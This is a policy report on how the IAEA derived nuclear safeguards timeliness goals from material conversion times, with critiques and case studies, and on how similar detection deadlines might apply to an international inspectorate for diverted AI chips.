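# Timeliness goals for AI chips: how fast diverted compute could become dangerous and how often it would need inspecting

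## Background: nuclear safeguards, AI chips and trained models

A timeliness goal is the longest delay that an inspectorate aims to allow between an abrupt diversion and its detection. Diversion means removing something from the uses and places that its holder has declared to inspectors. Timeliness goals come from nuclear safeguards, the checks by which the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) verifies that civilian nuclear programmes stay civilian. The agency bases its goals on how long a state would need to turn diverted material into the metal components of a bomb, and plans its inspections to match. Researchers and campaigners now propose international agreements on artificial intelligence (AI) under which inspectors would keep track of the chips that train and run AI models. Such an inspectorate would also need timeliness goals, but it could not simply copy the nuclear ones.

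### What nuclear inspectors verify

The Non-Proliferation Treaty has been in force since 1970. States that joined it without nuclear weapons agreed not to make or acquire them, and Article III requires those states to accept safeguards. According to the IAEA's safeguards glossary (2022), these checks cover all source and special fissionable material (in practice uranium, thorium and plutonium) in every peaceful nuclear activity under a state's control, wherever the activity takes place. The treaty also affirms every party's right to peaceful nuclear energy, so inspectors work within a large, lawful industry. A reactor operator may legally hold tonnes of uranium, and inspectors check whether all of it is still there.

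Inspectors detect missing nuclear material largely through bookkeeping. The operator of a plant records what it holds, receives and ships, and the state sends the IAEA reports drawn from those records. Inspectors compare the reports with the records, then check the material itself by counting fuel assemblies, weighing containers and taking samples for analysis. Seals and cameras help them establish that nothing moved between visits. A shortfall has to be explained, but it does not prove diversion, because every measurement has some error and material collects in pipes and filters.

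Inspectors cannot physically stop a state from diverting nuclear material. The agency's staff report what they find, and its Board of Governors decides what to do about a state that has broken its agreement. Detection therefore helps only if it comes early enough for others to act.

### Chips, models and weights

An AI chip is a processor specialized for the huge volume of parallel arithmetic that AI models require. Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell processors are the best-known examples, and Google and Amazon design their own, called the TPU and the Trainium. According to *What you need to know about AI chips*, an overview by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the AI industry, one chip draws around 1,000 watts at full load, about as much as a microwave oven. Nvidia's H100, the chip commonly used as a standard for comparison, cost $34,000 at its release in 2022.

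A single chip is of little use for training a large model. Developers link thousands of them through fast network connections into a cluster that can work on one computation, and house it in a data center that supplies power and cooling. Clusters vary widely in size. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that Colossus 1 in Memphis, which Anthropic agreed in 2026 to rent from xAI, has the capacity of roughly 300,000 H100s. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) calculates that the equivalent of a hundred H100s, with its cooling, fits inside a 12-metre container.

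The cluster produces a trained model, which is stored as a file of numbers called weights. The weights determine how the model turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. They are random at the start of a training run. The cluster then repeatedly feeds the model data, such as text, measures the error in its predictions, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce that error. This stage often lasts months and uses enormous quantities of data. Most developers follow it with post-training, which is further training that adapts the model to follow instructions, use tools or reason through a problem at length. Post-training usually takes less computing than the first stage, and anyone who already has a trained model's weights can skip straight to it.

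Running a trained model is called inference. It happens whenever someone asks a chatbot a question or sets an AI agent to work. Inference also needs chips, though running one copy of a model takes far fewer than training it did. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model, and the weights are easy to copy. A trillion weights at one byte each take up one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive.

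Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* gives estimates for the largest developers that cover computing for research, training and inference together. Largely the same chips can serve all three. An operator switches a chip from one use to another by loading different software, which leaves the machine looking the same.

### Measuring computing power

A FLOP is one arithmetic operation, such as an addition or a multiplication. Researchers measure the size of a training run in total FLOP and the speed of a chip in FLOP per second. Chips differ greatly in speed, so the number of chips is a poor measure of their total computing power. Epoch AI's public database *AI Chip Sales* therefore counts them in H100-equivalents, by comparing each chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations (arithmetic on short, imprecise numbers) with that of an H100. The rate for Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times that of an H100, so a million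 TPUv7s count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents.

A cluster's total computation is its speed multiplied by its running time. An H100 can perform about 2 × 10¹⁵ 8-bit operations per second, so a cluster of 10,000 H100-equivalents at full speed would perform about 2 × 10¹⁹ per second, or about 1.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP in a day. A cluster of 1,000 would need ten days to reach the same total.

Real clusters fall well short of this because chips spend time waiting for data from memory or from one another. Arithmetic on 16-bit numbers, which many training runs use, also runs at about half the speed. Still, the calculation gives a rough sense of the scale of the thresholds in the proposed agreements, most of which set the limit for a prohibited training run between 10²⁴ and 10²⁷ FLOP.

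The H100-equivalent is a rougher guide for inference, because memory and the links between chips can limit a running model more than arithmetic does. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the world's capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its capacity in 8-bit operations grew only 2.6-fold. An inspectorate that counted only H100-equivalents would have missed much of the growth in capacity for running agents.

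### How many chips there are

Epoch AI estimates that chip designers had sold a total of roughly 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. If chips take three months to get from sale to operation, about 16 million of these were running at that date; if they take six, about 12 million were. Koopmanschap and Barten give a figure of 20.2 million "chips", also from Epoch AI's data, but this is almost certainly in H100-equivalents. The two units are easy to confuse because the five largest designers had also shipped roughly 20 million physical chips by late 2025, some slower than an H100 and some faster.

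The gap between the number of chips and the number of H100-equivalents is growing. In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, shipped about 800,000 of them, and Epoch AI estimates their capacity at 2 million H100-equivalents.

The total has also grown considerably since the end of 2025. The world's stock tripled during that year, which implies sales of around 13 million H100-equivalents. The computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If that pace held through 2026, buyers would take about 33 million more, and the stock would pass 50 million around the end of the year. This is an extrapolation, but the 2.6-fold annual growth in capacity implies a similar number. A cluster of 10,000 H100-equivalents would be one five-thousandth of a stock that size.

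Nobody has an inventory of these chips comparable to the IAEA's inventory of declared plutonium. Epoch AI builds its estimates from company accounts, analysts' reports and the press, and most of its 90% confidence intervals span a factor of about two. Using customs data, it estimates that 72% of the computing power acquired since 2022 is in the United States and about 10% is in China. Ownership is harder to determine. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* lists a significant minority of the stock under "Other", and a chip's owner is often not its user, since OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all the computing they use from cloud companies. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that 15.7 million of their 20.2 million can be matched to an owning company, and that on the order of a million would remain unaccounted for after further tracing. Even less is known about exact locations. Epoch AI's catalogue of large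 data centers covers only 15% of the stock, according to Koopmanschap and Barten.

Much of this hardware is not used for the most advanced models. The five best-equipped AI developers together probably used less than half of the world's operational computing at the end of 2025, and much of the rest ranks advertisements and social media posts or runs smaller models. As in the nuclear industry, inspectors would face a large lawful stock from which a small part might be diverted.

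### Why some proposals would count chips

Chips are the easiest AI input to count. They are physical objects with serial numbers, whereas ideas and software spread freely, as do model weights once someone has copied them. Chips also come from a narrow supply chain. TSMC fabricates nearly all advanced AI chips, mostly in Taiwan. Three firms make most of the high-bandwidth memory that goes into them, and only the Dutch firm ASML makes the lithography machines that print the finest circuits. Huawei's chips, which made up roughly 6% of units in 2025, come from a separate Chinese supply chain. In principle, an inspectorate could follow each new chip from the factory to the data center.

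In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten of the Existential Risk Observatory compared eight published proposals for verifying or enforcing AI agreements. Seven of the eight include on-site inspectors, and a different seven include a register of chip locations. They divide the work into three tasks: bringing newly made chips under control, finding hidden existing chips, and making sure that chips already under control are used within the rules. Timeliness goals belong mainly to the third task, since they concern chips that inspectors have already counted. The paper's analysis ends at the detection of a violation and leaves open what response should follow.

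None of these schemes is in operation. As of December 2026, there is no international inspectorate for AI chips, and no state has to declare its stock to one. There are export controls, however. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022 and has changed the rules several times, but chips still go missing. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) puts the computing power that smugglers had brought into China by the end of 2025 at 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents. The median estimate is 660,000, about a third of all the computing power in the country. Indictments and investigative reporting account for nearly 300,000 of these. Such evidence can surface long after the chips have moved, and there is no deadline by which it must appear.

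### By what date must someone notice?

Suppose an inspectorate existed and 10,000 H100-equivalents left a declared data center today. The deadline for noticing would depend on how much work the new holder still had to do, and on how long responders needed to confirm the loss and decide what to do about it. Training a dangerous model from scratch would require a building, power and a network for the chips, time for the training run, and possibly research before the run could succeed. A holder who already had the weights of a capable model could skip most of this work.

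The nuclear method needs to be adapted for chips because plutonium becomes part of the weapon, while a chip does computation over time. A given bomb design needs a certain amount of plutonium, and keeping half that amount for twice as long does not make up the shortfall. Within limits, however, a party with a tenth of the chips can reach the same total FLOP by running them ten times as long, so the quantity missing and the time available cannot be set separately.

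Recovering diverted plutonium removes the means of making that bomb, but recovering diverted chips after a training run has finished may not remove the trained model. Its weights may already be stored elsewhere, and whoever holds them needs only enough other chips to run them.

Chips can also be diverted without being moved. An operator could start a forbidden training run on declared machines in the declared building, with every serial number in its registered location. An inspector who counted the chips would find none missing.

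## How the IAEA derives timeliness goals from conversion times

The IAEA's deadlines go back to paragraph 28 of INFCIRC/153, the 1972 model for the safeguards agreements that states without nuclear weapons conclude under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The paragraph makes the objective of safeguards "the timely detection of diversion of significant quantities of nuclear material" to weapons, to other explosive devices or "for purposes unknown", and the deterrence of diversion through the risk of early detection. The IAEA explained in a 1980 survey of its methods that "for purposes unknown" means inspectors do not have to find out what diverted material is for.

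The paragraph gives no figure for "timely" or for "significant", and nobody can draw up a year's inspection schedule without them.

### Who chose the numbers

The Standing Advisory Group on Safeguards Implementation (SAGSI), a panel of outside consultants, helped the IAEA decide how to evaluate its inspections. According to *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* (Cochran, 2005), the group identified four quantities that needed numerical values: how much missing material counts, how soon inspectors should notice, how likely they should be to notice, and how often they may raise a false alarm. In 1977 it submitted its estimates as provisional guidelines for planning and judging inspections, and the agency accepted them as such.

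The agency's staff already had working values for significant quantities, which SAGSI confirmed on a preliminary basis. SAGSI also recommended that the time allowed for detection be of the same order of magnitude as the time a state would need to turn the material into bomb components. Agency staff were working on the same problem. *Studies of Technical Criteria for the Application of IAEA Safeguards* (Shea, Tolchenkov and Hough, 1978) described a system of technical criteria then under development to clarify what paragraph 28 required.

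In a booklet on its inspection methods, the IAEA (1985) attributed the results to "technico-political judgement and consensus", and nobody claimed to have deduced them from physics. Nearly all the values of the 1970s still appear in the agency's 2022 glossary.

### How much material counts

A significant quantity is the approximate amount of nuclear material at which the possibility of making a bomb cannot be ruled out. The 2022 values are as follows.

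| Material | Significant quantity |
|---|---|
| Plutonium (with less than 80% plutonium-238) | 8 kg |
| Uranium-233 | 8 kg |
| Highly enriched uranium (20% or more uranium-235) | 25 kg of uranium-235 |
| Uranium with less than 20% uranium-235 | 75 kg of uranium-235, or 10 tonnes of natural or 20 tonnes of depleted uranium |
| Thorium | 20 tonnes |

The first three rows list "direct-use" materials, which can be used in a bomb without further enrichment or time in a reactor. The last two list "indirect-use" materials, which must first be enriched or irradiated in a reactor.

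An IAEA booklet from the early 1980s takes the direct-use figures from a 1967 United Nations report, which estimated that one explosive device requires, for example, 8 kg of plutonium that is more than 95% plutonium-239 or 25 kg of uranium that is at least 90% uranium-235. These amounts are larger than the critical mass, the minimum that can sustain an explosive chain reaction, because they include material unavoidably lost in manufacturing.

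The agency then took the cautious step of applying the same weights to material much less suited to bombs. It counts 8 kg of plutonium of almost any composition as significant, and 25 kg of uranium-235 even in uranium enriched to only 20%. The 8 kg threshold may still be too high, since Cochran and others argue that a bomb can need far less plutonium.

### How long conversion takes

The second table in the 2022 glossary gives conversion times, which are estimates of how long a state would need to turn each form of material into the finished metal components of a bomb.

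| Starting material | Conversion time |
|---|---|
| Plutonium, highly enriched uranium or uranium-233, as metal | 7–10 days |
| The same materials as oxides or other pure compounds, in fresh mixed fuel, or in scrap | 1–3 weeks |
| The same materials in irradiated fuel | 1–3 months |
| Uranium with less than 20% uranium-235 and uranium-233; thorium | 3–12 months |

Less refined material takes more work to convert. Metal needs only shaping, but an oxide must first be reduced to metal. That step adds little work for a pure compound, so pure compounds fall near the low end of the one-to-three-week range and scrap near the high end. Irradiated fuel is intensely radioactive, so it must be dissolved behind shielding and its plutonium separated out. Low-enriched uranium needs either further enrichment or time in a reactor to turn some of it into plutonium. The 1980 version of the table gave "order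 of one year" for low-enriched uranium, and by 2001 the agency had widened the estimate to three to twelve months.

The shortest estimate, seven to ten days, is reasonable for a state that has prepared well, judging by the uranium bomb dropped on Hiroshima. Its non-nuclear parts were complete before the last of the uranium arrived. Cochran reconstructed the schedule and, allowing two days for the journey from the enrichment plant at Oak Ridge, calculates that Los Alamos made the final components in nine days or less.

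The estimates assume that the state has already done everything it can without the diverted material. All the plants for conversion and manufacture exist. Workers have tested the processes, for instance by making dummy components from a substitute material, and engineers have built, assembled and tested the non-nuclear parts of the device.

This is far from true for most countries, and a state starting from scratch might need years. The assumption is cautious because a state could make all these preparations in secret before diverting any declared material, and inspectors who count that material would see nothing unusual. The IAEA compared its position with airport security, where staff check every bag without suspecting any particular passenger. Assuming the worst of every state also spared the agency from rating its members by how suspicious they looked.

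The estimates also exclude the time needed to transport the material to the conversion plant, assemble the device and carry out any later steps. In 1945, eleven days passed between the departure of the last uranium components from New Mexico and the bombing of Hiroshima. These omissions make the conversion time shorter than the full time to a usable weapon, which also makes the deadline earlier.

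The estimates, however, include no time for responding to a diversion. If an alarm sounds exactly one conversion time after the diversion, the components are already finished, and the only time left to respond is whatever the omitted stages take. A conversion time therefore measures only the diverter's work, and the further step that turns it into a deadline for inspectors is less cautious.

If a chip inspectorate followed the same method, it would assume that the diverter already had a powered building, a working network, data and tested training software. The conversion time for compute would then cover only the work that needs the diverted chips.

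### From conversion time to timeliness goal

In its 2001 glossary, the IAEA defined detection time as the maximum time allowed between a diversion and its detection, and said it "should correspond approximately" to the conversion time. The match can be loose, since the booklet of the early 1980s explains that "the same order of magnitude" meant a factor of one to three. For plutonium metal, with a conversion time of up to ten days, a detection time of thirty days would still satisfy the rule.

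The timeliness goals are the detection times that the agency actually aims for. The 2001 edition lists three:

- one month for direct-use material that has not been in a reactor, such as separated plutonium or fresh highly enriched fuel;
- three months for direct-use material in irradiated fuel;
- one year for indirect-use material.

In each case the goal is at or above the top of the range of conversion times. The goals for irradiated fuel (three months) and low-enriched uranium (one year) equal the longest estimates. For plutonium oxide, the one-month goal exceeds the upper estimate of three weeks. The gap is widest for metal, where the goal is three to four times the conversion time. A state that took plutonium metal the day after an inspection could finish turning it into weapon components about three weeks before the agency's deadline for detecting the loss. Cochran finds the conversion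 estimate reasonable but calls the longer goal "puzzling".

The shortest goal has also lengthened. In the early 1980s the IAEA reported inspection goals of two to three weeks for plutonium and highly enriched uranium. By 1985 the goal was "up to four weeks", and by 2001 it was one month.

Much of the explanation is practical. A full stock-take every seven to ten days would leave a plant that processes plutonium powders and solutions no time to produce anything. For each one, the operator would have to stop the process, clean out the equipment and, ideally, convert everything inside into a form that instruments can measure accurately, which the IAEA says often takes more than seven to ten days by itself. The agency put the practical limit at four such shutdowns a year and expected most operators to resist more than one or two.

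The IAEA therefore looked for other ways to meet the shorter goals. Cameras recorded spent fuel ponds, and inspectors reviewed the film every two to three months, which was enough for a three-month goal. At plants that were processing plutonium, inspectors took frequent partial inventories, and they were continuously present at some of the larger plants.

The IAEA described the timeliness goal as the detection time adapted to the conditions at a facility, and added that the goal also reflects the resources available for safeguards. So the one-month figure combines the estimated conversion time with a judgement about how often inspectors could reasonably visit. Jennekens and Lovett (1989), in *The Role of Timeliness in IAEA Safeguards*, found that opinions still differed on how to define timeliness and on how much of it safeguards needed.

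### Abrupt and protracted diversion

A state can divert a significant quantity of nuclear material, a bomb's worth, all at once (abrupt diversion) or in small amounts over a material balance period, the interval between one full stock-take and the next (protracted diversion). The IAEA treated these as the ends of a continuum. It also noted that putting material to a forbidden use counts as diversion even if the material never leaves the building, and the same applies to chips.

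The timeliness goals address abrupt diversion. A state that takes plutonium a few hundred grams at a time needs many months to gather 8 kg, so the agency considers a short detection time unnecessary. Inspectors in that case need accurate measurements, because the amount taken each time may be smaller than the measurement error.

The IAEA considered abrupt diversion less likely than gradual diversion. A state that took enough material for several bombs at once would know that the next stock-take would expose it, and it could instead legally withdraw from the treaty on three months' notice. Short detection times therefore guard against a case the agency thought improbable but could not rule out.

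The inspection goal, which is the target the agency sets for its work at each facility, has two components that reflect this division. The quantity component covers what inspectors must do to conclude that nobody diverted a significant quantity over the whole material balance period, and that nobody secretly produced or separated direct-use material at the site. Its main tool is the full stock-take, which the agency requires at least once a year. The timeliness component covers the periodic checks between stock-takes that let inspectors conclude that nobody abruptly diverted a significant quantity during the calendar year.

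A facility can meet either the timeliness or the quantity component without meeting the other. At a large processing plant, inspectors may visit often enough to meet the timeliness component while measurement error hides a slow loss. The early-1980s booklet gives this error as about 1% of the material measured, which at a big plant can exceed a significant quantity. For a few plants handling low-enriched uranium, the agency had to set its quantity goal as high as five significant quantities.

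### An example: a store of plutonium oxide

A hypothetical store holds 400 kg of plutonium as oxide, in 200 sealed cans of 2 kg each. Four cans contain one significant quantity. The material is a direct-use compound that has not been in a reactor, so its conversion time is one to three weeks and its timeliness goal is one month.

Inspectors visit on 1 March and find everything in order. On 2 March the state replaces four cans with dummies. If its hidden plant is ready, as the method assumes, it will finish the metal components between 9 and 23 March. The inspectors return on 1 April, thirty days after the removal, which is within the goal. By then the components have existed for 9 to 23 days.

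The state chooses when to act, and its best choice is right after the inspectors leave, because it then has the whole interval until the next visit. If it acted on a random day, it would have about two weeks on average. The interval between visits therefore cannot be longer than the timeliness goal, and it should be a little shorter if inspectors have to send samples to a laboratory before they can be sure.

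Inspectors must do more than arrive on time, because they would still count 200 cans on 1 April. They could skip cans they had already measured if the seals were intact, and would have a reason to look closer if a seal were damaged. If they cannot rely on the seals, they must measure the contents of a random sample of cans.

The size of the sample depends on how sure they want to be. The IAEA (2014) lists three levels of detection probability in its inspection rules, 20%, 50% and 90%, with the higher levels generally reserved for direct-use material. If *n* is the number of cans measured and the instruments always recognize a dummy, the probability of missing all four dummies is

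(200 − *n*)(199 − *n*)(198 − *n*)(197 − *n*) / (200 × 199 × 198 × 197).

Inspectors must measure 11 cans for a 20% chance of detection, 32 for a 50% chance, and 87, nearly half the store, for a 90% chance. At the 50% level, there is a one in four chance that inspectors would miss the dummies both in April and on a similar visit a month later. A timeliness goal sets when inspectors look, but it guarantees detection by that date only if the check is thorough enough to find what is missing.

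If the state instead takes one can every three months, it needs nine months to collect four, and the annual stock-take is the main defence. But the state can convert each can as it arrives, so only a quarter of the work remains when the fourth can leaves the store. Inspectors have more chances to notice the slower thefts, but the time left after the final one may be shorter than the table suggests.

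### How the State-level concept changed the role of the numbers

For years the agency applied these goals in much the same way everywhere. Its Safeguards Criteria, developed between 1988 and 1995, specified what inspectors should do at each type of facility and how often, according to the type and quantity of material there. The agency based the Criteria on the premise that any state might be able to convert diverted material. The IAEA later acknowledged that they listed activities without stating their objectives, and that inspectors came to concentrate on completing the list.

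In the 1990s, after the discovery of undeclared nuclear work in some states, the agency began to look at each country's nuclear activities as a whole, an approach it has called the State-level concept since 2004. For a state with a comprehensive agreement, which covers all its nuclear material, planning now begins with acquisition path analysis. Analysts set out the technically plausible sequences of steps the state could take to obtain one significant quantity of weapons-usable metal, without judging whether it intends to do so.

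The agency gives the example of a state with a declared uranium conversion plant and a declared research reactor. One path has four steps: divert uranium from the plant, make it into targets at a hidden workshop, irradiate the targets in the reactor, and extract the plutonium at another hidden site. Inspectors can look for each step and interrupt the path at any of them. How often they check a step depends on its priority, which is based on the state's technical capabilities, how close the material is to weapons use, how well the agency can detect the step, and how many paths include it.

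The IAEA has accordingly redefined detection time, which in 2001 meant the longest acceptable delay between a diversion and its discovery. It is now an estimate of the time available to detect a step on an acquisition path, for example the time from diversion to the end of the path. Detection time used to depend only on the material, but it can now also vary by country. The agency can also set a performance target for each objective, such as a required probability of detecting the loss of one significant quantity within a given period.

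The 2022 glossary still lists the conversion times and significant quantities, but its section on safeguards concepts no longer lists the three timeliness goals. In 2014 the agency planned to keep relying mainly on activities based on the Criteria to inspect declared facilities in many states, including those with only a comprehensive agreement. FDD (2017), published by the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, noted that the agency's internal guidelines still required minimum timeliness goals, but that its annual safeguards report no longer showed whether inspectors had met them.

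The agency can relax the goals for some countries. Where a state has accepted the additional protocol, which gives inspectors wider access and more information, the agency may reach the "broader conclusion" that all nuclear material in the country remains in peaceful activities. To reach it, the agency must have found no sign of undeclared nuclear material or activities. This makes it much less plausible that the state has a hidden conversion plant ready, as conversion times assume, so the 2001 glossary allows longer detection times. By 2014 the agency had State-level approaches in place for 53 states with the broader conclusion.

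Path analysis would partly suit chips, because parties differ greatly in what they already have, especially in whether they have the weights of a capable model. But inspectors would struggle to get evidence as good as the evidence that lets the IAEA relax its goals. A plutonium plant is a large installation that can leave traces, whereas no inspection could show that nobody in a country has a copy of the weights. An inspectorate that could not rule out such a copy would have to return to the premise of the Safeguards Criteria and set everyone's goal by the shortest path.

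## How the nuclear timeliness goals have held up

The IAEA has used much the same timeliness goals for about half a century, and critics have disputed most of the numbers behind them. Cochran challenged three of these numbers in 2005 at a conference of the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center, a Washington research group: the amount of nuclear material considered enough for a bomb, the time a state needs to convert it for use in one, and the time between inspections.

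### The size of a significant quantity

Cochran argues that the significant quantities for plutonium and highly enriched uranium are about eight times too large, which implies thresholds of roughly 1 kg and 3 kg. He relies on estimates of how much material a bomb needs at different levels of skill, made by the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group. A state with advanced designers could get a one-kiloton explosion from 1 kg of plutonium, and 20 kilotons, about the yield of the Nagasaki bomb, from 3 kg. A state with little skill would need 6 kg to get 20 kilotons.

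The factor of eight therefore applies to a skilled designer who accepts a small explosion. A crude first bomb would take an estimated 6 kg of plutonium, and manufacturing losses might account for the small gap between that and the IAEA's 8 kg. The same bomb made with uranium would take an estimated 16 kg, against the IAEA's 25 kg.

Lower thresholds would mainly make each visit harder. In the plutonium store described earlier, with 200 cans of 2 kg each, a state would need to take one can instead of four. Inspectors who measured 87 cans would then have a 44% chance of finding the dummy, down from a 90% chance of finding at least one of four. To get back to 90%, they would have to measure 180 cans. Cochran adds that smaller quantities could also shorten the conversion times, since there would be less material to process.

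### The length of the intervals

Cochran does not dispute the IAEA's estimate for metal. He accepts one week for pure compounds but considers three weeks too long, because a small shielded cell could turn several bombs' worth of a plutonium compound into metal in a few days.

For irradiated fuel, he accepts one to three months unless the state already runs a declared plant that separates plutonium. Such a state could take separated plutonium from the plant instead of stealing spent fuel, and rely on measurement error to hide the loss, so the conversion time for pure compounds would apply. Even one to three months may be too long an estimate. He cites an Oak Ridge National Laboratory study that found a crude separation plant would take four to six months to build but could produce its first 10 kg of plutonium metal about a week after starting up. The IAEA's method assumes that the hidden plant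 has already been built, so the conversion time would include only that week and the time needed to shape the metal, provided the fuel had cooled enough to handle.

The disagreement is widest for low-enriched uranium. The IAEA allows three to twelve months, but Cochran thinks weeks to months is more realistic for a state with a hidden centrifuge plant. The number of centrifuges needed depends heavily on the starting material. By his figures, a state that starts from natural uranium needs 1,084 centrifuges of a type Pakistan developed to make one significant quantity in a year. If it starts from fresh reactor fuel and is willing to waste half the useful uranium, it needs 179, and about 2,100 could make the same quantity in a month.

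He would set every timeliness goal at the low end of the conversion range, which means about a week instead of a month for metal and pure compounds. But he doubts that even this would help, since it would leave almost no time for diplomacy. He concludes that states without nuclear weapons should not hold a significant quantity of separated plutonium or highly enriched uranium, or run enrichment plants. If no practical inspection interval is short enough, the remedy is to limit what each party may hold, and an agreement on chips could face the same choice.

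### What defenders of the goals can reply

Safeguards are also meant to deter diversion through the risk of early detection, and that risk can deter a state even if detection isn't certain. A state planning a diversion cannot be sure that its dummies will pass inspection, that its hidden plant will work the first time or that nobody will talk. If inspectors came unannounced, at random times averaging once a month, the chance of a visit in any given ten days would be 28%, which might well be enough to dissuade a government.

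This reply is much weaker when visits follow a fixed monthly schedule, because a state that starts the day after one visit can finish before the next. Only the prospect of being exposed afterwards would still deter it, and that matters less to a government that expects to have a bomb by then.

Another defence of the numbers is that SAGSI, the advisory group that proposed them, never promised they would give timely warning in every case. It offered them only as provisional guidelines.

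Governments also disagreed about what inspections were for, and better estimates of conversion time would not settle that dispute. Jennekens and Lovett reported in 1989 that many member states were putting more weight on assurance that nobody had diverted anything, and less on deterrence through early detection. The agency's members also differed over whether to focus on detecting losses sooner or detecting smaller losses. An accurate inspection that comes a few weeks late still largely reassures a peaceful state's neighbours, but it does little to stop a state that has prepared everything and is racing to finish.

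### How often inspectors met the goals

The IAEA reviews its own performance in a yearly Safeguards Implementation Report. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies' *A Return to Transparent Safeguards Reporting* (2017) compares the editions for 2000, 2010 and 2015. In the edition for 2000, the IAEA scored facilities separately on the quantity and timeliness components of the inspection goal.

| Type of facility, 2000 | Number | Quantity goal fully met | Timeliness goal fully met |
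|---|---|---|---|
| Power reactors | 182 | 158 | 155 |
| Reprocessing plants | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Enrichment plants | 9 | 6 | 8 |
| Conversion and fuel fabrication | 38 | 34 | 38 |
| Other | 119 | 109 | 105 |

Overall, the agency fully met each goal at about 88% of facilities. It met the timeliness goal at every conversion and fabrication plant but did not fully meet the quantity goal at four of them. It fully met the timeliness goal at 85% of the 276 facilities with direct-use material and partly met it at another 7%.

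"Partly" was a lenient grade. It required inspectors to do the required checks in more than 70% of the intervals, and to exceed the time limits on stock-takes and on resolving discrepancies by no more than 30%. Inspectors could miss three of a plant's twelve monthly checks and still meet the first requirement. A missed goal was not evidence of diversion, and the agency looked into the reasons for each one. These scores measure whether inspectors kept to the schedule, so a facility could score perfectly on a schedule that Cochran considers four times too slow.

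The 2010 edition no longer reported timeliness and quantity separately, only whether inspectors had met their objectives. They had done so at 455 of the 503 facilities evaluated (90%). The 2015 edition gave no attainment figures. The IAEA still reports measures of effort to its members. *The Safeguards Implementation Report for 2018* (2019) lists 2,195 inspections in a year when 721 facilities were under safeguards, or about three per facility. That average is closer to quarterly checks than monthly ones, although only a minority of facilities hold material with a one-month goal.

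### Losses that punctual inspectors could not see

Kuperman, Sokolow and Lyman (2014) also criticize the goals. In *Can the IAEA Safeguard Fuel-Cycle Facilities?*, they argue that inspectors at plants that process nuclear material in bulk often could not tell that one bomb's worth was missing, even if they arrived on time.

Their main example is a plant that separates plutonium from 800 tonnes of spent fuel a year. About 1% of that fuel, or 8,000 kg, is plutonium, so a 1% measurement uncertainty makes the yearly balance uncertain by about 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. SAGSI had recommended a detection probability of at least 90 to 95%, with false alarms less than 5% of the time. For a 95% chance of detection with a 5% false-alarm rate, a loss must be a little over three times the measurement uncertainty. Kuperman and colleagues put the smallest such loss at 246 kg, more than 30 significant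 quantities. With the same measurement uncertainty, a loss of 8 kg, or one significant quantity, would raise the chance of an alarm from 5% to only about 6%.

The IAEA responded by adopting a looser target based on what its instruments could detect. It also uses seals and cameras, but a separation plant has too many pipes, valves and tanks for them to cover everything.

Shorter intervals would improve accuracy as well as speed. The same plant handles only about 150 kg of plutonium in a week, and 1% of that is 1.5 kg. The physicist Marvin Miller calculated in 1990 that weekly inventories could reveal the abrupt loss of one significant quantity. A large plant cannot stop for a full stock-take every week, so operators would have to measure much of the material while it was moving through the equipment.

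Two accidents of bookkeeping show how far practice could fall behind the one-month goal:

- At Sellafield in England, a broken feed pipe leaked liquid containing 190 kg of plutonium for eight months before anyone noticed. Euratom, the European nuclear inspectorate, was responsible for the plant and had the same one-month goal as the IAEA. The first clue came in March 2005 from the plant's own accounting staff, and it took another month to find the leak.
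- At Tokai in Japan, a plant making plutonium fuel had 69 kg unaccounted for by 1994. Most of it was probably powder stuck inside the equipment, but the measurements were too imprecise to exclude the diversion of a bomb's worth. The operator resisted opening the equipment until a campaign group made the discrepancy public. By November 1996 it had spent $100 million and reduced the gap to less than 10 kg, still not clearly below one significant quantity.

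Nobody has shown that either plant lost material to a weapons programme. In both cases the inspectorate had access, and at Tokai it knew about the discrepancy, so more frequent visits alone would not have established where the plutonium was. This kind of failure should be less of a problem for a chip inspectorate, because inspectors can count chips. That advantage would not extend to measuring how much computation the chips have done.

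### Iraq's plan to use the gap between visits

Iraq came closest to the abrupt diversion that timeliness goals are meant to catch. In 1990 it held highly enriched uranium in research reactor fuel from France and the Soviet Union, some fresh and some irradiated. The fuel was under safeguards at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad. After invading Kuwait in August, Iraq began a crash programme to extract the uranium and build one bomb by April 1991.

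IAEA inspectors were visiting Iraq about every six months. In November 1990 they found the fuel in place. Their next visit would have been around May 1991, a month after Iraq planned to have a bomb.

Gulf War bombing in January 1991 stopped the work before Iraq had extracted any of the uranium, and the bomb design was also unfinished. Inspectors later accounted for the fuel, but they learned of the plan only in 1995, after Hussein Kamel, the official who had ordered it, defected to Jordan.

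A six-month interval was too long by the IAEA's own standards, which called for monthly checks on significant quantities of fresh highly enriched uranium and quarterly checks on irradiated fuel. Cochran notes that limited resources and the resistance of member states keep inspections less frequent than the goals require. Monthly visits would probably have exposed this diversion well before Iraq had a bomb, because it still had to process the fuel and finish the design. The IAEA's goals assume that a state has completed all other preparations. That assumption was much too pessimistic about Iraq, so keeping to the goals would have given inspectors useful extra time.

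Iraq's larger effort, to enrich its own uranium, took place at sites it had never declared. Inspectors could not have found them by checking the reactor fuel at Tuwaitha, however often they visited. The discovery of these sites led the IAEA to develop the additional protocol, which its Board approved in 1997.

### Iran's unverified uranium

Inspections in Iran were once frequent enough to leave a comfortable margin for warning. In 2014, Kuperman and colleagues reported that inspections took place about every two weeks, some unannounced. They cited estimates that Iran would need two to four months to enrich enough uranium for one bomb from its existing stocks. They warned that twelve times as many centrifuges could cut this to two weeks, and inspections every two weeks would then no longer guarantee a warning.

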